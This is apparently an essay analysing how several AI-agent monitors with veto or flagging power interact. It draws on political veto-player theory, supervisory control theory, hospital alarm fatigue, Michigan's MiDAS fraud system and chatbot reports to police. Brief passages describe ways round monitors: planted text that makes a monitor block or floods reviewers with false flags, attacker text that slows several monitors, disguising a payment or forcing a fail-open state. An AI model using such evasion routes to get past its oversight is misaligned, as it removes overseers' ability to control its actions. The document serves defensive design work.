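If an action needs the approval of several monitors, any one of them can stop it. Each extra monitor may catch harmful actions that the others miss, but it also stops more harmless ones. Monitors that each work correctly can still leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. Political scientists study a similar problem in governments, where a new law often needs the consent of several parties or institutions.

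### Veto players and the winset

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players. Each party in a coalition government is usually one too.

The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, nothing changes. If it is small, only small changes are possible, and these may not be worth the effort. Tsebelis therefore uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, which is how hard it is to change the status quo significantly.

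With the options on a line, as in Cameron and McCarty's model, a veto player with the ideal xᵢ accepts every option that is closer to this ideal than the status quo s is. These options form the set

Wᵢ = {x : |x − xᵢ| < |s − xᵢ|},

and the winset for n veto players is

W = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ.

The winset contains only options that are in every one of these sets, so an additional veto player can remove options from it but never add any.

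For example, suppose the status quo is 0 and two veto players have ideals at 2 and 5. The first accepts anything between 0 and 4, and the second anything between 0 and 10, so they can agree on anything between 0 and 4. The table shows what happens when a third veto player joins them.

| Ideal of the third veto player | Options it prefers to 0 | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
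| 7 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 | −2 to 0 | None |

A veto player at 3 makes no difference wherever the status quo is, because its ideal lies between those of the players at 2 and 5. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A veto player at 7 also makes no difference, but only because the status quo is 0. If the status quo were 6, the players at 2 and 5 could agree on anything between 4 and 6, but the player at 7 would reject all of it.

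Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that absorption also works when a decision involves several issues. With two issues, for example, each option is a point on a plane. If every existing veto player prefers option X to the status quo, their ideals all lie on X's side of the line that cuts the segment between X and the status quo in half at a right angle. Any point between those ideals is also on that side, so a new veto player whose ideal is there prefers X too.

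The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to gridlock. Ten parties with similar views may agree on many changes, while two parties on opposite sides of the status quo can't agree on any. Whoever makes the proposals also has less influence when the winset is small, because they have fewer options to choose from.

### Evidence from European lawmaking

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. The relationship remained after he accounted for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the one before.

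The effect was small and rested on few cases. According to Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, the study covered 75 laws, and the most divided government produced on average only about one fewer than a single-party government. Ganghof adds that the result would lose statistical significance without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had more time to pass laws because they were in office for so long.

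*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger test, covering about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms collected from reports on 13 countries over 20 years. Across all types of government taken together, ideological distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But greater distance did reduce the number in minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

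These are the coalitions that need the consent of every member party and of nobody else. In a larger coalition, the other parties may be able to outvote a reluctant one, and a minority government needs votes from the opposition. The theory therefore did best where only the governing parties had a real veto, and each of them had one.

After a political compromise in 1966, the European Community's Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on legislation, normally decided by unanimity, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting in many areas, which requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. *In the shadow of the vote* (Golub, 1997) notes that nearly all accounts describe the 1970s as a time of stagnation and the years after 1987 as much faster. Tsebelis likewise credits the new rule with hundreds of pieces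 of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years.

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, illustrate the expected effect with a council of seven governments whose ideal policies are evenly spaced from 1 to 7 on a scale. Under unanimity, any status quo between 1 and 7 is stuck, because every change would make at least one government worse off. If five votes are enough, only a status quo between 3 and 5 is stuck.

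They then examined 5,183 legislative proposals from 1984 to 1994. Decisions on proposals that required unanimity took an estimated 4.8 times as long as decisions on those that a majority could pass, after adjustment for subject, type of law and year. Decisions took almost four times as long when the European Parliament had a formal role, which in some procedures included a veto.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the voting rule, because governments may have kept unanimity for the most contentious questions, and controlling for broad subject categories would not fully correct for that. The process as a whole also slowed, with the median wait rising from around 110 days for proposals made between 1984 and 1988 to 392 days for those made in 1993.

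Golub (2007) found serious methodological problems in four earlier studies of decision speed in the EU, but his own analysis still found that majority voting sped up the most important types of legislation. *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* provides better evidence that an additional veto player causes delay. Its quasi-experimental study of the years 2005 to 2011, during which a treaty extended the European Parliament's veto to more subjects, found that giving the Parliament more power prolonged decisions.

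### When is gridlock harmful?

Having many veto players protects good policies as well as bad ones. For this reason, Tsebelis (2002) takes an "agnostic position" on stability in *Veto Players*. People who want to keep established civil rights have reason to welcome a system that is hard to change, but people living under a government controlled by a small minority do not.

For example, Tsebelis expects governments with many veto players to keep whatever pattern of budget deficits they already have, and he cites research that found this. Italy and Switzerland both have many veto players, but Italy continued to run high deficits and Switzerland low ones. Some economists had argued instead that such governments run up larger deficits because nobody takes responsibility for the total.

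The theory also assumes that the status quo continues if nobody agrees on a change. Tsebelis points out that the result of not agreeing is sometimes worse than the status quo, which makes the ability to act quickly more important. A failed server is one example, because the damage grows while an agent waits for its monitors to agree on a repair.

When veto players can't agree, someone else may make the decision. Tsebelis argues that the US Supreme Court was able to order school desegregation partly because the elected branches could not easily overrule it. Similarly, if AI monitors block too much, users may switch them off, as some Claude Code users already do with permission checks.

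### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, required unanimity. Under a rule called the liberum veto, a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had already passed. Historians usually date the first use to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let the session continue past its time limit.

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Only one Sejm passed any laws under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763. Powerful nobles and foreign governments could prevent a reform by bribing just one deputy.

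The deputies could get around the liberum veto by forming a confederation, a temporary association whose Sejm decided by majority. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto contributed to the Commonwealth's collapse by making reforms that might have strengthened the state much harder to pass, but its neighbours were also far stronger militarily.

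### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof accepts that people with a veto use it to further their interests, but doubts that studies of veto players show much more than this. One difficulty is deciding who the veto players are. When a British government with a large majority made concessions on pension reform, for example, one researcher explained the concessions by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. If researchers can divide up a government whenever the theory would otherwise fail, they can explain almost any result.

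Another difficulty is that researchers cannot observe preferences directly. They often use experts' left-right ratings of parties instead, which may be a poor guide to what a party wants on a particular law. If a test based on such ratings failed, defenders of the theory could blame the ratings. Ganghof therefore doubts that Tsebelis's study of labour laws could confirm or refute the theory.

Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof thinks finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve. If the parties within each country changed their minds in the same way, the number of veto players would hardly have mattered.

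Finally, veto players with the same formal power may use it differently. An opposition party may block a law it prefers to the status quo because it doesn't want the government to get the credit. Ganghof describes this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal policy that a party will accept, divided by the distance between that ideal and the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1, so a party accepts any law it prefers to the status quo.

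Suppose that, in the earlier example, the veto player with an ideal of 5 has a ratio of 0.6. The status quo is 5 away from that ideal, so this player accepts only options within 3 of it, from 2 to 8. The other veto player still accepts anything between 0 and 4. The two can now agree only on options from 2 to 4, half the previous range, although neither has changed its ideal.

### Monitors don't bargain

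The basic logic of the winset applies to AI monitors without any assumptions about preferences. If any monitor can block, the agent can take only the actions that every monitor allows, so adding a monitor can't expand the agent's options.

If two monitors use the same risk estimate, and one blocks at 30 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, the stricter monitor absorbs the more lenient one, because it already blocks everything the lenient one would. If they make separate estimates, the lenient monitor may still block something whose risk the strict one has underestimated.

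Some of Ganghof's objections are less serious for monitors. Engineers can test a monitor on thousands of cases and record what it blocks, which nobody can do with a political party. They also know which monitors can stop an action and which can only flag it, so they can count the veto players correctly, as long as no action bypasses a monitor.

However, most monitors check an action against a rule or a threshold, whereas a veto player in Tsebelis's theory compares it with the status quo. Such monitors may therefore block an action that would clearly improve matters. The release rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is closer to Tsebelis's theory, because it compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

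A monitor that applies a threshold also cannot make a deal, because it has nothing to trade. Schulz and König describe how governments win over a reluctant partner by offering payments or giving way on another issue. Such bargaining takes time, but it can produce a decision where the simple theory predicts none. Gridlock among monitors may therefore be harder to resolve than gridlock among politicians.

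The agent's only option is to look for an action that every monitor accepts. If five monitors each independently accept half of the agent's proposals for some sensitive step, all five will accept only about 3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 9 per cent. Retrying never helps if no action is acceptable to every monitor.

### Wrong blocks from several monitors

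Wrong blocks add up across monitors as they do over a long task. If n independent monitors each have a false-positive rate of p, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Five monitors with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent each would together block 4.9 per cent of harmless actions. In a task with 50 checked actions, the chance of at least one wrong block would rise from 39 per cent with one monitor to 92 per cent with five. By the same calculation, if each of a parliament's 170 members had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, someone would object 82 per cent of the time.

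Real monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, they would block 1 per cent of harmless actions, the same as one monitor. If no two ever made the same mistake, they would block 5 per cent. The combined rate must be between these figures, so engineers can calculate the worst case without knowing how the mistakes are related.

Identical monitors would also add no protection, because they would miss the same harmful actions. The differences that make monitors worth combining often also make their wrong blocks add up. For instance, two monitors trained on different data may each catch attacks that the other misses, but each may also block harmless commands that the other would allow.

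### Correct monitors that leave a task stuck

Several monitors can stop a task even if none of them makes a mistake. Engineers have studied this problem in supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for factories and other systems that move from one distinct state to another. A controller in this theory, called a supervisor, can prevent some events but cannot make any happen, so it has much the same power as a veto-only monitor.

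A good supervisor has to enforce its rule and leave the system a way to finish its task from every state it can reach. Ramadge and Wonham showed that two supervisors can each meet both requirements alone but fail the second when they act together.

Suppose an agent has to update an online shop. It first takes the shop offline, and can then bring it back by installing the new version or restoring the old one. Two monitors check its actions.

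- The review monitor blocks the installation of any version that nobody has reviewed. Nobody has reviewed the new version.
- The security monitor blocks the restoration of any version with a known security flaw. The old version has one.

The agent can take the shop offline whichever monitors are running. With only the review monitor, it can then restore the old version. With only the security monitor, it can install the new version. With both, it can do neither, so the shop stays offline.

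To state the general condition, let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of complete tasks that the two monitors allow, each written as a sequence of actions. Let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of the sequences in K, including the complete ones. The monitors do not conflict if

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

In words, whenever both monitors allow the agent to begin something, there has to be at least one way to complete it that both allow. The shop fails this test because both monitors allow the agent to take it offline, but there is no way to complete the update that both allow.

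Schneider's result that combined monitors enforce all their rules at once still holds, since no unreviewed or flawed version is running, but no other version is running either. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the conflict, because each one blocks correctly by its own rule and lets the agent finish when it is the only monitor.

The best solution is to stop the agent from taking the shop offline until it is allowed at least one way to bring the shop back. The old version, with its flaw, then keeps running until someone reviews the new one. But neither monitor has a reason to block the shutdown, because neither has information about the other's rule. Some other component, or a person, has to check the rules together.

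The number of combinations in such a check grows quickly. Ten monitors with five possible states each have 5^10 combinations, or almost ten million. A computer can handle that number, but each additional monitor multiplies it by five. Monitors built from language models do not have a short list of states, so engineers would have to run sample tasks with every monitor switched on and look for tasks that get stuck. This could reveal common conflicts but would not rule out rare ones.

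### How many votes should a block need?

The main reason to use several monitors is that together they miss fewer harmful actions. If each of five monitors misses 20 per cent of harmful actions, independently of the others, all five miss the same action only about 3 times in 10,000. Requiring two monitors to object before an action is stopped can keep much of this benefit while reducing wrong blocks.

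The table assumes that each monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions and misses 20 per cent of harmful ones, and that all mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 20% |
| Five monitors, one objection blocks | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Five monitors, two objections block | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Five monitors, three objections block | 0.001% | 5.8% |
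| Five monitors, all must object | Almost none | 67% |

When any one monitor can block an action, the action needs unanimous approval, as laws did in the Polish Sejm. Requiring two objections lets through fewer harmful actions and stops fewer harmless ones than using a single monitor does. Compared with requiring unanimous approval, it lets through slightly more harmful actions but stops far fewer harmless ones.

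Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Unanimous approval would lead to about 490 wrong blocks, and the two-objection rule to about 10. Unanimous approval would stop only 0.06 more harmful actions on average, which is about 7,500 extra wrong blocks for each additional harmful action stopped. That would be worthwhile only if the harm was very great or the wrong blocks did almost no damage.

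Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code already works somewhat like a two-vote system, because it blocks an action only if both of its stages object. The second stage prevents most wrong blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through, because a mistaken approval by either stage is enough to allow an action. The two-objection rule in the table does better because any two of its five monitors can block an action.

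These calculations are too favourable to groups of monitors if the monitors share weaknesses, as Karne's did. Suppose 10 per cent of harmful actions fool all five monitors, and each monitor independently misses enough of the remaining actions to bring its total miss rate to 20 per cent. Requiring two objections instead of one then barely reduces protection, because the group misses about 10 per cent of harmful actions either way.

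A fair comparison also has to count wrong blocks. Five monitors that together block 4.9 per cent of harmless actions should be compared with a single monitor whose threshold has been lowered until it also blocks 4.9 per cent. At that lower threshold, the single monitor would miss fewer harmful actions. In Karne's tests the best single monitor did better than the group in this comparison, so a company may gain more from improving one monitor than from adding others.

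The choice of rule also affects how easily an attacker or a fault can stop work. If every monitor has a veto, planted text that makes one of them refuse can stop everything, just as one bribed deputy could end a session of the Sejm. If a block needs two objections, the attacker has to affect two monitors. Requiring two objections helps less when the monitors are built from similar models. Zhou and colleagues developed text against one monitor that also greatly slowed others, so the same text might affect two monitors at once.

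Requiring two objections to block an action works badly when the monitors have different jobs. Suppose one monitor checks payments, another checks deletions and a third checks messages. Only the payment monitor would object to a fraudulent payment, so the payment would go through. When only one monitor checks a rule, that monitor needs to be able to block alone.

Designers could combine the two approaches by assigning a group of monitors to each rule and letting any group block an action if at least two of its members object. With three groups of five monitors and the error rates above, the system would wrongly block about 0.3 per cent of harmless actions, compared with 14 per cent if each of the fifteen monitors had a veto. But running fifteen monitors would be expensive, and two groups with incompatible rules could still leave the shop offline.

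## Are monitors that only flag safer than monitors that block?

A monitor that only flags avoids the harm of wrongly blocking legitimate work. It also protects less, because a flag prevents harm only if someone reads it in time, judges it correctly and has the power to act. A flag can also do serious harm if people or software punish someone because of it.

### What flagging asks of the reader

A monitor that can only flag won't stop an agent after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other. Two such monitors with incompatible rules can't leave a shop offline, and one that takes 20 minutes to reach a verdict doesn't delay anyone.

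The protection now depends on people as well as on the monitor. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, r the share of those flags that someone reads while there is still time to prevent or undo the harm, and j the share of those that the reader judges correctly. The share of harmful actions that the system prevents or undoes is then

s × r × j.

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code caught 83 per cent of the dangerous actions in the company's own test, and a monitor that blocks stops every action it catches. If the same monitor only flagged actions for people to review, and the reviewers reached half of the flags in time and judged 90 per cent of those correctly, they would stop about 37 per cent of the dangerous actions.

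The share of flags that people read in time depends on how many they get. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of them, or 400. A person who spends three minutes on each flag can read 160 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 240 a day. After five days 1,200 flags are waiting, and a person reading them in order would take seven and a half working days to reach a new one. At the 8.5 per cent error rate of the monitor's fast first stage, the company would need about 53 full-time readers to keep up. A more sensitive monitor can therefore prevent less harm, because people read a smaller share of its flags in time.

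An attacker could exploit this limit by planting text that makes a monitor object to harmless actions. If the monitor can only flag, these false alarms would not stop the agent, but they could make a real warning easy to miss.

### Alarms in intensive care

The best measurements of how too many warnings affect people come from hospitals. A bedside monitor in intensive care sounds an alarm when, for example, a patient's heart rate leaves a set range, but it cannot treat the patient. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites an international standard that defines an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. By the paper's count, fewer than 23 per cent of intensive care alarms are actionable.

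Other estimates vary widely. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, report that 72 to 99 per cent of alarms needed no action in earlier observational studies, and up to 94 per cent in more recent reviews. Many of these alarms are technically false, for example when a patient moves or an electrode loses contact with the skin.

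Staff who hear such alarms all day can develop alarm fatigue. They become less sensitive, respond late, silence alarms they should have checked and sometimes miss an emergency. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, that the Joint Commission, which accredits healthcare institutions, reported for 2009 to 2012. The count does not show how many of these deaths alarm fatigue caused, and there is no matching count of patients whom alarms saved.

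### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospital software also warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that may be dangerous for the patient, for example because it interacts with another one. Doctors can usually override the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of records from a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors there had overridden 6,551 of 7,098 interaction warnings for inpatients, about 92 per cent. That is near the top of the range of 49 to 96 per cent across healthcare systems cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025.

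Doctors who override a warning may still follow its advice, so an override rate can overstate how often they wrongly ignore warnings. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for an override were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1 per cent). So in about three-fifths of the overrides, the doctor claimed to be following the advice. Some may have picked whatever reason closed the window fastest, but *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also describes doctors who override a warning and act on it later, by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test. In that study's survey, 88.4 per cent of respondents rated the warnings moderately to very useful.

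To find out how many overrides are mistakes, someone has to read the patients' records. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* did this for a sample of the 39,286 warnings that one hospital's software gave on 374,133 medication orders. The reviewers picked 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode and examined 382 warnings, of which doctors had overridden 200. Only 28 of the warnings examined (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant, so most of the overrides were reasonable.

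Doctors also made the opposite error of letting irrelevant warnings stand. They did not override 182 warnings, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, since only 28 of all the warnings reviewed were relevant. A false flag can thus change a decision that was right, much as a wrong block does. The warnings reviewed were probably worse than the hospital's average, because the reviewers deliberately chose drugs whose warnings were often overridden.

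The habit of overriding alerts can still cause harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that doctors also dismiss the warning that could have prevented an injury. The professional testers in Anthropic's study, who approved most of the dangerous commands and more of them as a session went on, may have developed a similar habit.

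### Does it help to send fewer alerts?

Cutting alerts seems to help, though the evidence is stronger for staff response than for patient outcomes. The December 2025 review describes a large academic hospital whose new system gave 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92 per cent were clinically insignificant, so about four were significant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. This cut alerts by 75 per cent, to about 12 per admission, and staff accepted the new alerts more readily. If the redesign kept all four significant alerts, their share rose from a twelfth to a third of the total.

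Intensive care staff can adjust alarm limits for each patient. Ferreira and colleagues cite a project that changed the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 per cent and got up to 43 per cent fewer needless alarms. But another of their nine studies found more alarms after such adjustments, and a meta-analysis they cite found that alarm programmes had a small overall effect. Few of the studies measured whether patients did better. This is a serious gap, because the easiest way to reduce alarms is to set the limits so wide that the monitor also fails to sound in an emergency.

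### MiDAS and automatic penalties

Unlike a bedside alarm, the flags of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) had further effects even when nobody responded to them. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to look for fraudulent claims, and Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to work without human oversight. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), it flagged 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

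MiDAS could flag a case and also decide it by itself, which the agency called auto-adjudication. A suspicion then became an official finding of fraud without any staff member judging it, and many people had to pay restitution.

One cause of error was that the agency spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and treated the average as proof of work in every week. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

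The state reviewed some of the automated findings in 2016 and found that 93 per cent were wrong, though that figure may not hold for all 53,633 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that a further review of 28,000 cases was about half finished by May 2017. Staff had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5 per cent, and 72 per cent of the reversals involved averaged wages. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so this is a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

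The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time. As a result, the agency did not receive complaints that might have exposed the mistake early. It stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

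A flag that triggers a penalty unless someone intervenes is effectively a decision to penalize. An AI monitor that officially only flags would also be making decisions if other software closed an account or froze a payment whenever it raised a flag. Human review helps only if the reviewer checks the facts. A clerk who averaged the wages over the quarter, as MiDAS did, would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

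### Flags that reach the police

AI companies' monitors also flag the people who use their chatbots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software picks out conversations that may involve violence and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that since July 2026 the company has also planned to tell parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence.

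The dispute over that threshold sharpened after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and employees debated whether to tell the police, according to CGTN (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but had not reported it, because reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

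In this case the monitor detected the danger, and people read the flag months before the attack. Banning the account, a kind of block, could cut off access to ChatGPT but could not prevent a shooting. Only a report to someone outside the company might have prevented it, although nobody knows whether the police would have stopped the attack. A flag can help prevent harm that no veto over an AI system could, because it can go to people with much wider powers. Those powers also mean that a mistaken flag can do more damage than a mistaken refusal.

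OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

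Others object that companies report too much. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scans conversations and may report threats to the police, Al-Sibai described users as incensed. Two later cases show why each side believes it is right.

In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI alerted the FBI. Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had boasted of.

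In the other case, a Brazilian farmer discussed killing his eight-year-old son with ChatGPT. OpenAI's report went to the FBI, then to Brazil's justice ministry, then to the state police, who arrested him on 19 June. They believed he planned to act by the following day. A police official said that everything the company reported proved accurate, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a BBC report (2026). The farmer denies any intention to harm his son, and spent 54 days in custody without being charged. His lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Experts interviewed by Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, also stress that such messages need to be read in their full context.

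Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge over violent statements she made to Claude. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged the statements, which then went to human review, though Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the case. The commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) counts two police reports by the company within six weeks and criticises it for publishing no threshold for either.

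Suppose a monitor flags 90 users who are planning violence and 10,000 who are not. Under strict criteria, reviewers report half of the dangerous users and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones to the police, or 45 and 50 people. Under looser criteria, they report 90 per cent and 2 per cent, or 81 and 200. With the looser criteria, the police hear about 36 more dangerous people and 150 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next, because a phone call harms an innocent person far less than 54 days in jail.

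Nobody outside the companies has the real numbers. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations it had reviewed. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

### When is a flag enough?

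Whether to flag or block an action depends mostly on how likely someone is to undo the harm in time. Let h be the share of the monitor's objections that are correct, L the loss from a harmful action, W the cost of a wrong block, u the chance that a reader prevents or reverses the harm, and c the cost of reading one flag. Flagging is cheaper on average than blocking if

h(1 − u)L + c < (1 − h)W.

Suppose one in six of a monitor's objections is correct, which is close to the estimate for Claude Code's monitor if one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that reading a flag takes almost no effort. If readers can't undo any of the harm, flagging is better than blocking only when a harmful action does less than five times as much damage as a wrong block. If readers undo nine in ten harmful actions, that limit rises to 50 times.

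Flagging works well for changes to a draft or a separate branch of code, because nothing is lost if a person reviews them the next day. It also works well for harms that build up slowly, such as an agent gradually overspending its budget. It works less well for a payment to a stranger or the publication of a password, because the damage is usually complete before anyone opens the flag.

A monitor should not raise more flags than people have time to review. At three minutes per flag, one person can review 160 a day, or fewer if some need longer investigation. A company that gets more flags than its staff can review has to hire more reviewers or make the monitor more selective. The hospital studies suggest that asking staff to pay closer attention will not be enough alone.

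Readers also need the authority to act on what they find, for example by suspending the agent, withdrawing its passwords or restoring a deleted file. If they need approval from a manager who is away until Monday, an agent flagged on Friday evening can continue all weekend.

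## How can blocking power be limited without losing its protection?

Designers can make a veto less dangerous by varying the threshold for a block, delaying the decision until there is more evidence, and making wrong blocks easy to correct. Each measure has its own risks. Most of these measures depend on how the harm from a wrong block compares with the harm from a missed danger.

### The break-even rule

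Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, B the cost of a wrong block and H the cost of a missed harm. Blocking the action costs (1 − p)B on average, and allowing it costs pH. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > B / (B + H).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule for any system that sorts cases into two classes. If H is 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 per cent when a wrong block causes a loss of 10, and 9.1 per cent when it causes a loss of 1,000. A monitor should then block an action with a 1 per cent chance of harm in the first case but allow it in the second.

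One threshold can't suit every action, because the costs differ. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a legitimate card payment loses $20 because it annoys the customer, and one that refuses a fraudulent payment gains $20 because this may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 2 per cent of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

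(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x),

which is about 40 per cent for a $10 payment and 2 per cent for a $10,000 payment. Costs also change during a task, so the credit in a bank transfer needs a higher threshold than the debit.

The rule is a poor guide when H is very large. If H is a billion and B is 10, the threshold is one in 100 million. To show with reasonable confidence that a type of action is safer than that, a tester would need about 300 million cases without harm. H would also be a guess, and if it were 1,000 times too high, the threshold would be 1,000 times too low.

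The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 5 per cent of the actions it rates as 5 per cent likely to be harmful are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average gap between such estimates and the actual frequencies of 12.7 percentage points for Llama Guard 4 and 8.8 points for the best monitor in the comparison. An error of that size may hardly matter if the threshold is 50 per cent, but it makes a threshold of 0.1 per cent almost meaningless.

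In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make predictions, for example about loan approvals, and then decide whether to act on each one or ask a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling one small model that a mistake was four times as bad as asking barely improved its decisions. After training on worked examples, the model applied the rule for when to ask almost perfectly when told how accurate its predictions were, but chose correctly only about 84 per cent of the time without that information. Although these models judged their own predictions rather than another system's actions, a monitor may also learn a decision rule more easily than it can estimate the probabilities the rule requires.

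### Fixed rules for the worst actions

Designers can avoid estimating tiny probabilities by forbidding the worst actions outright. In *Kairos*, a monitor published in October 2026, the operator can write rules such as a ban on deleting a project's history, and the language model that decides doubtful cases cannot override them. Persuading the model therefore doesn't help an attacker where a rule applies.

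However, a fixed rule blocks justified exceptions. For example, a rule against rewriting a project's history would block a programmer who may need to do so to remove a password saved there by mistake. Actions that the rules don't cover still need judgement.

A monitor may also fail to give a verdict without being attacked. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in a filter that detects unsafe topics. Designers can choose whether a system fails open or closed for each type of action, and *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a possible dividing line. It singles out actions that change something outside the agent, such as a ledger or a live service, and that the agent cannot freely and immediately undo. Payments, emails and code deployments would then wait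 for a verdict, while reading and drafting could continue. The risk is misclassification, because an attacker who disguises a payment as a harmless request could get it through by preventing the monitor from giving a verdict.

### Holding effects until the evidence is in

Some wrong blocks happen because the monitor has to decide too early. *Cordon* (2026) points out that a monitor cannot reliably distinguish a harmful sequence of events from a harmless one if the two look identical to it. In that situation, waiting may help even though better judgement doesn't.

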